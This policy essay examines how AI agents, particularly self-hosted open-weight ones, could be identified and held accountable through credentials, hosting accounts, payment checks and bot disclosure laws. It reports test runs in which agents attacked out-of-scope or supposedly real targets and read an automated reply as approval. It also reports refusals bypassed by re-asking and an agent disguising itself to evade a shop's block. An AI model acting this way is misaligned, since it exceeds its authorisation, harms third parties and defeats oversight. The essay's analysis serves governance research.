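| Check | Does it need the agent's cooperation? |
|---|---|
| An agent shows an ID to a service that would accept it without one | Yes |
| An agent follows a website's robots.txt file | Yes |
| An agent sends its own ID when it starts a sub-agent at another provider | Yes, unless other software adds the ID automatically |
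| An agent asks a person before a risky step | Yes if the agent decides when to ask, no if the service refuses to act without approval |
| A seller enforces a spending limit | No |
| An issuer enrols people in person | No, although a person may lend the credential afterwards |

Checks that need an agent's cooperation depend on its training and instructions. These seem to work most of the time, even in harsh conditions, since the great majority of AISI's 122 runs went as intended. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid misusing the internet connection or deceiving people, because it was unclear whether models trained to behave well needed such instructions. In the September simulations, AISI clearly stated that only listed, local targets were in scope, but Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on other simulated targets.

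Giving the model better information did not reliably help either. In a follow-up described in The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, edited to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model attacked as often as before. It could agree that an attack would be harmful and then go ahead, having wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models showed this biased reasoning less often. Anthropic found the same tendency in its own incidents, along with a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.

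These were all hacking exercises, in which a model may have good reason to think nothing is real, so they probably overstate how often a shopping assistant would ignore a rule. Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour immediately. Such monitoring does not need the agent's consent, but it must run wherever the agent does.

A request for permission can move from one row of the table to another. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra often asked before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If a separate system had blocked the action until a named person approved that particular target, the vague reply would not have authorised the attack, however the model interpreted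 it.

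## Can banks, platforms and phone companies enforce identity on open-weight agents?

The companies running the agents in the incidents of 2026 could end a run at any time. But when someone downloads a model and runs it on a home computer, no provider gives the agent an identifier, keeps its logs or can switch it off. If dangerous operators choose self-hosted agents, oversight infrastructure will mostly cover people who were willing to follow the rules anyway.

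Developers can do little about this after a release. A developer who publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Users can also remove the safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models so far does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

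The usual argument is that open-weight agents still have to deal with businesses that can check their identity. A bank can refuse a payment order from an agent without a credential, whatever model the agent runs. The business receiving the request then enforces identity, rather than the company that provides the agent.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The objection would matter less if self-hosted agents were much weaker than the best ones. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch's general capability index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

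AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It gave models 70 tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

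A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October, puts GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, six to seven months behind. The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, a measured gap of four months would be seven or eight.

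Even an eight-month gap gives defenders little time to prepare. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. If the lag of four to seven months held, open-weight models would match them between August and November. AISI warns that its results do not predict this, and early tests in July give that caution some support. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models. But the lag would have to be years long for self-hosted agents to be a minor concern, and nothing in these measurements suggests that it is.

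### Many open models run on somebody else's servers

Li, He and colleagues (2026) note in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that businesses often use open-weight models through a hosting company, much as they would use a closed model, rather than running the models themselves. The hosting company then has an account for the operator and can stop the agent.

Hardware is one reason. The infrastructure company Yotta Labs (2026) says that Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised AI chips, and that GLM-5.2 needs a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, or four at lower numerical precision. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) explains that even an organisation with its own chips can run short of memory when many people use an agent at once. SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers in May 2026. Its report, *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%, but trail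 closed models*, found that 79% used open models, but only 51% of those developers ran them in finished products. Developers complained mostly about deployment, maintenance and infrastructure, and seldom about the quality of the models.

Hosting companies handle enormous volumes. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of traffic on Vercel's AI Gateway, which passes developers' requests to many different models, rose from 11% in April to a record 62% on 22 August. Fireworks, which hosts open models, says it processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. *Thomson* (2026) describes an organisation whose own system processed 370 billion tokens over several months, an amount Fireworks would process in less than 15 minutes.

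These figures don't show how much open-model use is self-hosted, because a gateway or hosting company has data only on its own customers. Some organisations run open models themselves on a large scale. Self-hosting GLM-5.2 cost the organisation in *Thomson* 19.7% less than outside hosts would have charged. The payments company Stripe handles 50 million requests a day with open models on its own chips, according to Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*. These are reputable companies that a bank can easily identify, so self-hosting does not always mean anonymity either.

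What matters for oversight is who has an account for the operator:

| Where the model runs | Who has an account for the operator | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| On a hosting company's servers | The hosting company, perhaps with logs of the model's inputs and outputs | The hosting company |
| On rented machines | The cloud company, usually without such logs | The cloud company |
| On the operator's own machines | Only the internet provider | The operator |

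Criminals have so far used hosted models too. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who broke into several Mexican government bodies with Claude Code and GPT-4.1. They argue that such operators want the best available models and the convenience of hosting. That is probably true, but we know most about these cases because the hosts kept logs. A criminal who ran their own model would be less likely to appear in a list of known cases.

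Companies that rent out AI chips could also ask for identification, as the second row of the table suggests. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for several activities, including renting chips. An agent that needed 64 chips to run a copy of itself would then have to name a principal or find a cloud company that didn't check. But Yotta Labs lists a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, as running on a single graphics card. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the best models within a year. Agents that can run entirely out of reach of these checks are therefore probably about a year behind the frontier, which is further back than the best open-weight models but still capable enough to be a concern.

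### What can a counterparty ask for?

A self-hosted agent has no provider, but it usually has an operator and a principal, either of whom could be responsible for what it does. A bank that wants someone to answer for a payment can ask for a credential naming the principal, without asking about the model. The lack of a provider is therefore a less serious objection than it first appears.

Chan and colleagues suggest that demand for credentials could come from governments, which could require banks to obtain an ID for large transactions by AI systems, or from big companies, which could avoid dealing with agents that have no ID. Some businesses already have their own reasons to want credentials. Visa and Mastercard, for example, have both introduced schemes for recognising approved shopping agents. Chan and colleagues want to cover services for contacting people as well as payments, because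 an agent could persuade someone to do things that it cannot do itself.

Agents could easily avoid an ID requirement on the special connectors they use to reach a service, since any programmer can write a connector without the requirement. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest restricting the service itself, for example with limits that would slow an agent without troubling a person. Suppose a messaging service lets an account without an ID contact only 20 new people a day. Few humans would notice the limit, but a scammer who wanted his agents to reach 10,000 people a day would need 500 accounts. Getting that many would be difficult only if each account cost money.

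In 2025, Chan and colleagues proposed *agent channels*, which are separate entrances for agents. A shop could offer agents a simplified interface with higher limits and require an ID to use it. More ambitiously, agents could have their own block of internet addresses. The separation would work like the guest network on a Wi-Fi router, which restricts what unfamiliar devices can do. If malicious instructions began to spread from agent to agent, the shop could close the agent channel and keep serving people.

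A channel helps only if agents use it. The paper suggests that a website could watch for visitors who act faster than a person could, then monitor them more closely or restrict what they can do. A self-hosted agent could respond by slowing down. It would lose one of its advantages over a human fraudster, but its operator could compensate by running more copies. Agents are also hard to distinguish from ordinary software, because an agent can write a simple program to visit the site for it. Ordinary programs have no agent IDs, so a business that serves both would have to decide how to treat programs that have never needed one.

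### Free credentials for people who host their own agents

If businesses begin to demand IDs, people who run their own models will need a way to get them. Otherwise, as Chan and colleagues note, they will have to use a hosting company or go without some services. Chan and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that automatically gives websites free security certificates. The software people use to run models could request an ID from such a service and attach it to the agent's messages. Chan and colleagues leave the details to future work.

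The hard part is deciding what the service would check. Let's Encrypt confirms that the applicant controls a web address, which software can do in seconds. An agent with an ID issued in the same way could build up a reputation with a shop, but a bank could not use the ID to find out who is responsible for the agent, and one person could request a million IDs. Solving these two problems would require an identity check, which costs money and takes time.

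People could reuse identity checks they have already passed. A bank or phone company that has verified a customer's identity could issue her a credential to attach to any agent she runs. Chan and colleagues (2025) also mention that identity credentials for agents could build on national digital wallets or the accounts people already use to log in to other websites. Hobbyists would then not need a new identity check, but people without a bank account or digital wallet would still be left out.

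### Money and the way round the banks

Hadfield and colleagues worry that agents could accumulate money faster than regulators could respond, either on an operator's instructions or in pursuit of their own goals. They suggest limiting the kinds of transactions that agents can make, requiring more checks before agents get access to payment systems, and preparing procedures to freeze rogue agents' accounts. All of these measures work on a self-hosted agent as long as the bank knows or suspects it is dealing with one.

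They also see that strict rules could backfire by driving agents to cryptocurrency, where anyone can open a wallet without an identity check, nobody can reverse a payment, and there is little oversight. They think extending identity checks across the whole economy would be onerous and hard to do consistently. Their fallback is to train agents to refuse unregulated currencies. AISI points out that anyone with the weights can often undo that kind of training, so the fallback is weak for open-weight agents and works best on agents that banks could have supervised anyway.

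Cryptocurrency is still less useful to an agent than a bank account. Most landlords, employees and shops don't accept it, and in many countries exchanges that convert it into ordinary money must check their customers' identities. An agent can avoid these checks by buying only from sellers who accept cryptocurrency, some of whom sell computing power. Cutting agents off from banks would therefore hinder a rogue agent but not stop it, and would also push honest users of unregistered agents towards payment systems with fewer protections.

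### One careless business in twenty

Refusal by almost every business may not be enough. Suppose an agent needs a single account for renting computers, 20 companies offer equally good ones, and each company has a 95% chance of requiring an ID. If the companies decide independently, the chance that at least one does not require it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The result depends heavily on how many businesses would serve the agent's purpose:

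| Chance that each business requires an ID | 1 business | 5 businesses | 20 businesses | 100 businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

For an agent to have less than a 5% chance of finding a business that doesn't require an ID among 20, each business would have to require one with a probability of about 99.7%.

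The services in the first column have no substitute. An agent trying to empty a particular person's savings account can't turn to a less careful bank, because only that person's bank can move the money. Identity requirements should therefore protect the account much better than they can stop an agent from renting a computer or posting online. A registry of agents could help banks a lot even if cloud companies ignored it.

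Businesses do not decide independently, though, which could make it either more or less likely that all 20 require an ID. A law could make them all do so at once. Without one, each company that starts to refuse unidentified agents sends more customers to those that still accept them, so the last company to accept them has the most to gain from continuing. But that company would also attract most of the abuse, and other businesses might notice and stop dealing with it. Whether they can depends partly on how the market is organised, and two earlier attempts to spread credentials turned out quite differently in this respect.

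### How HTTPS spread, and who else used it

*HTTPS* encrypts the connection to a website and lets the browser check that the site controls its web address. No authority forced websites to adopt it. Chan and colleagues attribute its adoption to awareness of its benefits and pressure from browsers, search engines and other organisations. From July 2018, Google's Chrome labelled every site without HTTPS "not secure". Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public at the end of 2015, provided free certificates, which sites need to use HTTPS. In February 2020, Let's Encrypt reported that the share of page loads using HTTPS worldwide had risen from 58% in June 2017 to 81%.

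This is encouraging for credentials that self-hosters could get easily. A small site could get a certificate without a large company's permission, and it lost visitors if it didn't have one. But nearly all visitors reach websites through a handful of browsers, so a few companies could put pressure on millions of sites. Agents, by contrast, deal with thousands of separate businesses. The closest equivalents to the browser companies are the card networks and companies such as Cloudflare, which already check signed requests from bots for many websites.

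Fraudsters adopted HTTPS too. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, reported that 84% of *phishing* sites, which imitate real companies to steal passwords, used it in the last quarter of 2020. Most of their certificates were genuine, because a certificate confirms only that its holder controls the web address, and a fraudster who registers a misspelled version of a bank's address does control it. HTTPS still protected data on the way to these sites. But when almost everyone has a credential, it no longer helps distinguish honest holders from dishonest ones, and the same would probably be true of a free agent ID.

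### What happened when phone companies had to sign calls

The scheme closest to an agent ID is the American one for authenticating phone calls. Scammers had long made calls appear to come from a local number or a government office. Under *STIR/SHAKEN*, the phone company where a call begins signs a statement about the caller's number, and the company that delivers the call can check the signature. The statement comes in three strengths:

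- **Full**: the company knows the customer and has established that she may use this number.
- **Partial**: it knows the customer but not whether she may use the number.
- **Gateway**: it knows only where the call entered its network.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large phone companies to use the system on the internet-based parts of their networks from 30 June 2021, and gave many smaller ones more time. The number of robocalls hardly changed. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received 50.5 billion in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024, although its count includes appointment reminders and other calls that people want. But robocall complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission fell from more than 3.4 million in fiscal year 2021 to about 1.1 million in fiscal year 2024. Regulators were also suing robocallers during those years and phone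 companies were blocking more calls, so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to signatures.

Call signing has several weaknesses that anyone designing agent IDs would recognize. Older telephone equipment drops signatures in transit, so the receiving company can't safely refuse every unsigned call. A scammer can rent a number legitimately and get a full signature. A small phone company that relies on robocallers for its income has little reason to vet its customers closely.

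Cutting off the source of robocalls seems to have worked better than labelling the calls. In July 2022, the FCC told phone companies to stop carrying calls from an operation that sold fraudulent car warranties, and it later reported that calls of this kind had fallen by 99%. Phone companies must file their anti-robocall plans in a public database, and they may not accept calls directly from a company that isn't listed there. In August 2025, the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from the database at once.

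This rule makes a careless phone company less useful to scammers. A scammer may find one company in twenty that will take his calls, but they can reach the victim only through her own phone company, which can refuse calls from the careless one. Banks could do something similar with transfers from institutions that do not check agents' principals. It would be much harder for discussion forums, because a careless forum can show a post to readers without anyone else's consent.

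### May a shop turn away a customer's agent?

All of this assumes a business may refuse an agent whose user is a welcome customer. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting over that in court since November 2025. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for them. Amazon wanted the agent to identify itself. It said the agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that when Amazon tried to block it, Perplexity got around the block within a day. Perplexity answered that an agent with the customer's permission is entitled to go wherever the customer may go.

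In March 2026, a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found that Comet probably had its users' permission to enter their accounts but not Amazon's, and that computer-access law required both. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month, so the ruling favors shops only provisionally. It would not require every agent to identify itself, but if a shop has the right to refuse an agent, it can make identification a condition of entry.

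A court order binds a company that can be located, but Amazon might never notice a customer running an open-weight agent at home through an ordinary browser. If it did, it could still close the customer's account, which is attached to a payment card and a delivery address. The account therefore gives a shop much of what people expect from an agent ID. The dispute also shows why a shop might abuse a right to refuse agents. A shop that earns money from advertising has a commercial reason to turn away agents that ignore advertisements, however well those agents identify themselves.

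### An attacker does not ask for service

Refusing to deal with unidentified agents works only when an agent needs someone's consent, and an agent that breaks into a computer doesn't need it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The model worked out from the published fixes which flaw each one repaired. It succeeded for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A person with an outdated browser has no chance to ask the agent for a credential. Only a faster update would protect her computer, even if every bank in the world required credentials.

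In AISI's tests on simulated networks, a full-length run cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models it matched. At those prices, attackers have little financial reason to use a closed model and accept its monitoring.

Many attacks need a service at some point. A thief with stolen bank details has to move the money somewhere, and a gang that locks a hospital's files has to collect the ransom. Identity checks on accounts could make such attacks less profitable and so less common. The checks do nothing against attackers who only want to cause damage, or who can use what they steal without selling it. Against those attackers, defenders must rely on ordinary security work, some of it done by open-weight agents. The Next Web reports an argument by Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, that a system that stops one attack can stop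 millions more. A critic answers that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

### Who pays for the requirement?

Most people who run open-weight models are not trying to hide. AISI lists good reasons to run them: the data stay private, users can adapt the model to a task, nobody can withdraw it, and some safety research needs access to the weights. An identity requirement that only large providers could easily meet would take away some of these benefits.

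Fixed costs are heaviest for small users. If registration cost $300 a year, a hobbyist whose agent made ten bookings would pay $30 per booking, while a travel company with a million bookings would pay 0.03 cents. A small firm might instead rent an agent from a big provider whose credentials every bank already accepts. That would reduce competition, and *Thomson* warns that organisations that rely on a managed service may face rising prices they can't easily escape.

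Researchers have a different problem, because they change their models constantly. Constellation Research cites a Hugging Face count of 180 to 210 new public variants of Alibaba's Qwen models every day in the first seven months of 2026. If an ID certified a particular version of a model, someone would have to examine about 200 a day for Qwen alone, and most would be gone or altered before anyone finished. An ID that names only the responsible person would stay valid through these changes. A bank would know less about how the agent might behave, but it could limit the size of the payment instead.

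The burden on hobbyists also depends on when businesses ask who an agent is acting for. Few hobbyists would be affected if a bank asked for the principal's name before a €20,000 transfer, and most of those have already shown the bank their passport. Nearly all hobbyists would be affected if websites asked for it before letting an agent read a public page, and the websites would gain very little because the agent could read the same page through an ordinary browser.

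## Do bot disclosure laws lead to identity requirements for agents?

Each bank or website can decide for itself whether to ask whom an agent is acting for, but a law could require all of them to ask. Several governments already require certain AI systems to tell people that they are not human. These *bot disclosure laws* look like a natural starting point for agent identifiers, because a legislature that already requires agents to disclose that they are AI might next require them to disclose which AI they are and whom they are acting for. How likely that is depends on the scope and purpose of the existing laws.

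### California's bot law

The California Legislature's *SB 1001* (2018) took effect on 1 July 2019 and was the first state law of its kind in the US. It applies to bots, which it defines as automated online accounts whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. Using a bot to communicate with someone in California is unlawful if the user means to do all of these things:

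- mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity
- knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication
- bring about a sale or purchase, or influence a vote in an election

Suppose a hotel's chat agent calls itself Anna and claims to work at the front desk. The hotel has probably broken the law if the agent falsely tells a guest that only one room is left, but probably hasn't if everything it says about the room is true, even though the guest still believes Anna is a person.

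The hotel can avoid liability under this law by disclosing that Anna is a bot. The notice must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. It doesn't have to name the hotel, the provider or the model.

The definition suits the social media bots of 2018 better than today's agents. If Marta's agent shops from an account that she also uses, many of the account's actions are hers, so the account may not count as a bot. The law also covers only communication "online", meaning on a public-facing website or app, so it may not apply to agents that make phone calls.

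SB 1001 sets no penalty, names no enforcer and puts no duties on platforms or hosting companies. Private individuals cannot sue under it directly, although they and regulators may try to use California's unfair competition law, as Mondaq's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* explains. There seems to have been little public enforcement in the law's seven years.

A later bill would have filled some of these gaps. The text in AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025) drops the intent test for anyone whose bot communicates autonomously. Whatever the topic of conversation, the bot would have had to disclose that it was a bot at first contact, answer truthfully when asked, and not try to pass as human. State and local prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The bill did not become law. A committee held it in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). Even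 this stricter bill would not have required a bot to identify its operator.

### The disclosure laws that followed

Later laws mostly ask whether people could be confused, not whether someone meant to deceive them. Many apply to *companion chatbots*, which are designed for friendship or emotional support. These are the main ones:

| Law | Applies from | When it requires disclosure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
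| California SB 1001 | July 2019 | A bot misleads someone to make a sale or influence a vote | None of its own |
| Utah's AI Policy Act | May 2024, amended 2025 | A consumer clearly asks, or a licensed professional uses AI in a high-risk interaction | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| China's labelling rules | September 2025 | A service generates or distributes AI-made content | Set by existing internet laws |
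| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | A business's chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human | Those for unfair trade practices |
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Someone talks to an AI companion, with a reminder every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | A companion chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human | Users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
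| China's rules on human-like services | July 2026 | A service imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users | Orders to correct or suspend the service |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2026 | An AI system interacts directly with people, unless it is obvious that it is AI | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 1119 | Mainly July 2027 | A companion chatbot talks to a minor and must not claim to be human | Fines and private lawsuits |

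Article 50(1) has the broadest scope. It requires providers to design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI, whether they are shopping, complaining or chatting. It applies from 2 August 2026, a date the EU's July 2026 amendments left unchanged. The amendments gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty in Article 50(2) to mark generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect.

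An agent that complies with the rules in one jurisdiction may not comply with those in another. *AI Identity* warns that an agent that meets the EU's transparency requirements may still break China's labelling rules.

### Five things a counterparty might want to know

Suppose an agent phones a hotel and introduces itself as fully as anyone could wish: "I am an AI, a copy of the system concierge-4 with the number 83c1. I am calling for Marta Ruiz, and I may book one room for up to €300." The introduction contains five pieces of information, and each would require something different from legislators and engineers:

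1. **That it is an AI.** A spoken or written sentence is enough. It needs no credential, because people seldom have much to gain by pretending to be software.
2. **Which system it is.** A law would have to define a system and decide when an update creates a new one. The provider would have to sign the answer, since otherwise any agent could claim to be a well-tested one.
3. **Which instance it is.** Someone would need a legal duty to give each instance an identifier and to keep the links between copies and sub-agents. Counterparties would have to record the identifiers, or nobody could use them later.
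4. **On whose behalf it acts.** Somebody would have to verify the principal's identity, for example a registry that holds it in escrow. The law would have to settle who can learn the name and on what grounds.
5. **With what authority.** The hotel would need a delegation token that it could check. The law would also have to determine when an agent's promise binds its principal, and who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority.

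Nearly all the laws in the table require only that people learn they are dealing with AI. China's labelling rules also require each file to contain hidden data that names the service provider and gives the content a reference number. This data can help trace a fake photograph to the service that made it, but it does not identify the agent that sent the photograph to a victim.

Some other laws identify systems. China requires many public AI services to file with the government and display their filing number, and the EU will require providers to register most high-risk systems in a database. But all copies of a system share one entry, so neither scheme would help a hotel find out which copy made a booking.

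### How far disclosure could help identifiers along

The best argument for treating disclosure laws as a precursor to identity requirements is that a company that must already build an AI notice into every conversation could attach an identifier to it at little extra cost. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2025 that identifiers could be part of the duty to inform people under Article 50(1). The guest would see "You are talking to an AI", while her phone stored the identifier in case she needed to complain. The consumer agencies and attorneys general who enforce the disclosure laws would also find such complaints easier to investigate.

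But a company can comply with Article 50(1) without using an identifier. An identifier alone would not be enough either, because few guests would understand from "concierge-4:83c1" that they were talking to a machine. Attaching one is therefore convenient but optional, unless regulators or technical standards push companies towards it.

Existing laws have so far done little to provide tested definitions, which is another way they might help. Legislators keep writing new definitions, and with so little enforcement, courts have had few chances to test even the oldest. SB 1001 covers automated accounts. AB 410 would have covered accounts and applications that a reasonable person could take for human. An agent that books a room through a hotel's programming interface would probably fall outside that definition, since nobody would mistake it for a person. More recent bills cover any software that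 accesses a website, or software that a user has authorised to act on a large platform.

Disclosure laws are also meant to protect people from being misled, while a bank handling a payment order needs to check that the customer authorised it. The bank may not need to know whether a person, an agent or a script sent the order. Article 50(1) protects only natural persons. SB 1001 counts companies as persons, so it could cover a bot that deceives a business. But if two agents negotiate a sale and neither reveals that it is an AI, it is hard to say who has been misled about what.

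Disclosure laws rely on operators being willing to obey them. A $2,500 fine will not persuade a fraudster to disclose that his agents are AI. The law gives prosecutors another charge to bring once they have found him, but it does not help them find him. An identity requirement can do more, because a bank can refuse any agent that has no credential, whereas it can refuse an agent for hiding that it is an AI only if it can detect that the agent is one.

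Laws on companion chatbots may lead companies to identify their users rather than their agents. *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, published by the American free speech organisation FIRE, objects that SB 1119 pressures companies to verify their users' ages. A company has to know whether a user is a child before it can apply the rules for children. A teenager might then have to prove her age, even though the chatbot would not have to tell her who operates it.

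### Identity rules that publishers want

As of early December 2026, no law in the US, the EU, China, Japan or Singapore seems to require AI agents in general to carry an identifier or join a register. Several bills would move toward such requirements for particular purposes, but none of them arose from concern about chatbots passing as human.

News publishers want to know which bots are copying their articles. In the US, three members of the House of Representatives introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would prohibit using a "stealth bot" in ways that would probably harm or "burden" a website, technically or commercially. It would also prohibit disguising a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI (both prohibitions are quoted in Brown (2026), *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*). The Federal Trade Commission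 (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and state attorneys general could seek civil penalties, according to *Bilirakis, Lee and Foushee Introduce Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*, from Rep. Bilirakis's office.

The bill's ban on posing as a human is a disclosure rule for the benefit of websites, so it offers some support for the idea that disclosure can develop into identification, even though the bill comes from publishers and not from the campaign against deceptive chatbots. Daly and Noble (2026) report in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots* that two senators introduced their own version in November, and describe it as requiring bots to identify themselves so that websites can block the bad ones more easily.

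New York's legislature has gone further with a similar bill. *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) reported in June that both chambers had passed the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, which needed only the governor's signature. A news organisation that believed a hidden crawler had harmed its site could request a subpoena requiring a service provider to identify whoever was responsible. It could also seek an injunction and damages. TV Technology's *New York Cracks Down on AI Bots* quotes publishers who value being able to enforce the law themselves.

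The subpoena matters for attribution because it provides a legal route from an anonymous bot to a name, which most technical proposals lack. It would work even on a bot with no identifier, if an internet or hosting company knew the customer. Tobitt also describes a British bill on automated software, but it is unlikely to become law without the government's support.

### Registration in exchange for access

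Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closest to a general system of identity and delegation for consumers' agents. Its stated purpose is to promote competition. It would give people the right to use an agent of their choice on any platform with more than 50 million US customers, on the same terms as if they used it themselves. In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the FTC. A large retailer could no longer keep out a rival's agent merely for commercial reasons, as Amazon is accused of wanting to do in its dispute with Perplexity.

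The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, sets out how this would work:

1. The provider registers, possibly by certifying its own compliance. The FTC or an approved certifier evaluates the registration within 180 days.
2. The user authorises the agent and can withdraw that permission at any time.
3. The platform verifies the request and gives the agent access, unless the provider is unregistered, the agent repeatedly helps fraud, or the user has withdrawn consent. The platform can also set reasonable security standards.
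4. The agent may pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express and specific permission, and the second agent takes on the same duties.
5. If the agent breaks its duties, the FTC can remove its provider from the register.

The draft registers providers, not agent instances, so a company running a million agents would register once. But it also asks NIST to find or develop standards for delegation credentials, for verifying an agent's identity and registration, and for revoking permission in real time. If those standards included instance identifiers, the system could provide all five pieces of information in the hotel example.

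Someone who runs an agent only for herself would count as a provider, so a hobbyist with an open-weight model would have to register with the FTC before her agent could use a large platform's agent interface. Self-certification would keep the cost low, but dishonest providers could also self-certify easily. They might operate for up to six months before anyone evaluated them, and Edelman's study of website seals suggests they would be eager to join.

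Those who didn't want to register might be able to avoid it by using an agent that controls a user's browser and deals with the platform as though it were the user. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that the bill doesn't address such agents. The bill assumes that agents will connect through a separate interface. The firm also notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user or who pays when an authenticated agent acts without authority. A platform could therefore have excellent evidence that Marta's agent exceeded its permission and still not know whether she owes the money.

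The formal version, S. 5051, was introduced on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and went to the Senate's commerce committee. This bill and the other federal bills will lapse and have to be reintroduced if Congress does not pass them before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

### Security proposals and "birth certificates"

The Hugging Face attack also prompted the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House introduced in September. The bill would give NIST a year to write standards for deploying agents securely. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the standards would cover tamper-proof logs and a continuous, machine-readable inventory of an organisation's agents. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to follow them.

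An inventory lists the agents running on an organisation's own network. It would have helped OpenAI more than Hugging Face, which needed to identify somebody else's agents. *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS, likewise describes the bill as targeting agents inside government and corporate networks.

Talk of "birth certificates" for agents has a similarly narrow basis. On 10 August 2026, Douglas Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, told a conference that agencies needed a common identity system for users, devices and AI agents. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) compares this system to a digital birth certificate, apparently the reporter's phrase. Cossa was discussing the government's own networks. He planned to begin testing identity tools that autumn and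 did not propose requiring private agents to register.

Such a programme could still influence the private market, because companies that sell agents to the government might use the same identity system for other customers. But a law for the public internet would have to work without the control an intelligence agency has over its own network, where it can require every agent to have an identity and disconnect those that don't.

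Outside the US, Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026, and its cybersecurity agency has issued advice on authenticating agents and preventing identity spoofing, but both are guidance rather than law. *AI Identity* lists a Chinese draft on virtual humans that would prohibit using them to get past identity checks. This would protect existing checks on people but wouldn't create an identity for the agent. The EU is giving citizens digital identity wallets, which it designed for people rather than agents.

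Political interest in AI is growing, at least in the US. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Lau, Frame and colleagues find it unclear what Congress will do and think states may move faster. If so, each state could define an agent differently before there is a federal identifier.

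### When a bot has a good reason to hide

A message can be labeled as coming from a bot without identifying the person who sent it. Requiring that person's name would restrict anonymous speech, which has strong protection in the US. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Courts have been more willing to let governments require plain factual statements in advertising, so a shop that must label its chatbot has a weaker objection than a political writer who must give her name before her agent can post.

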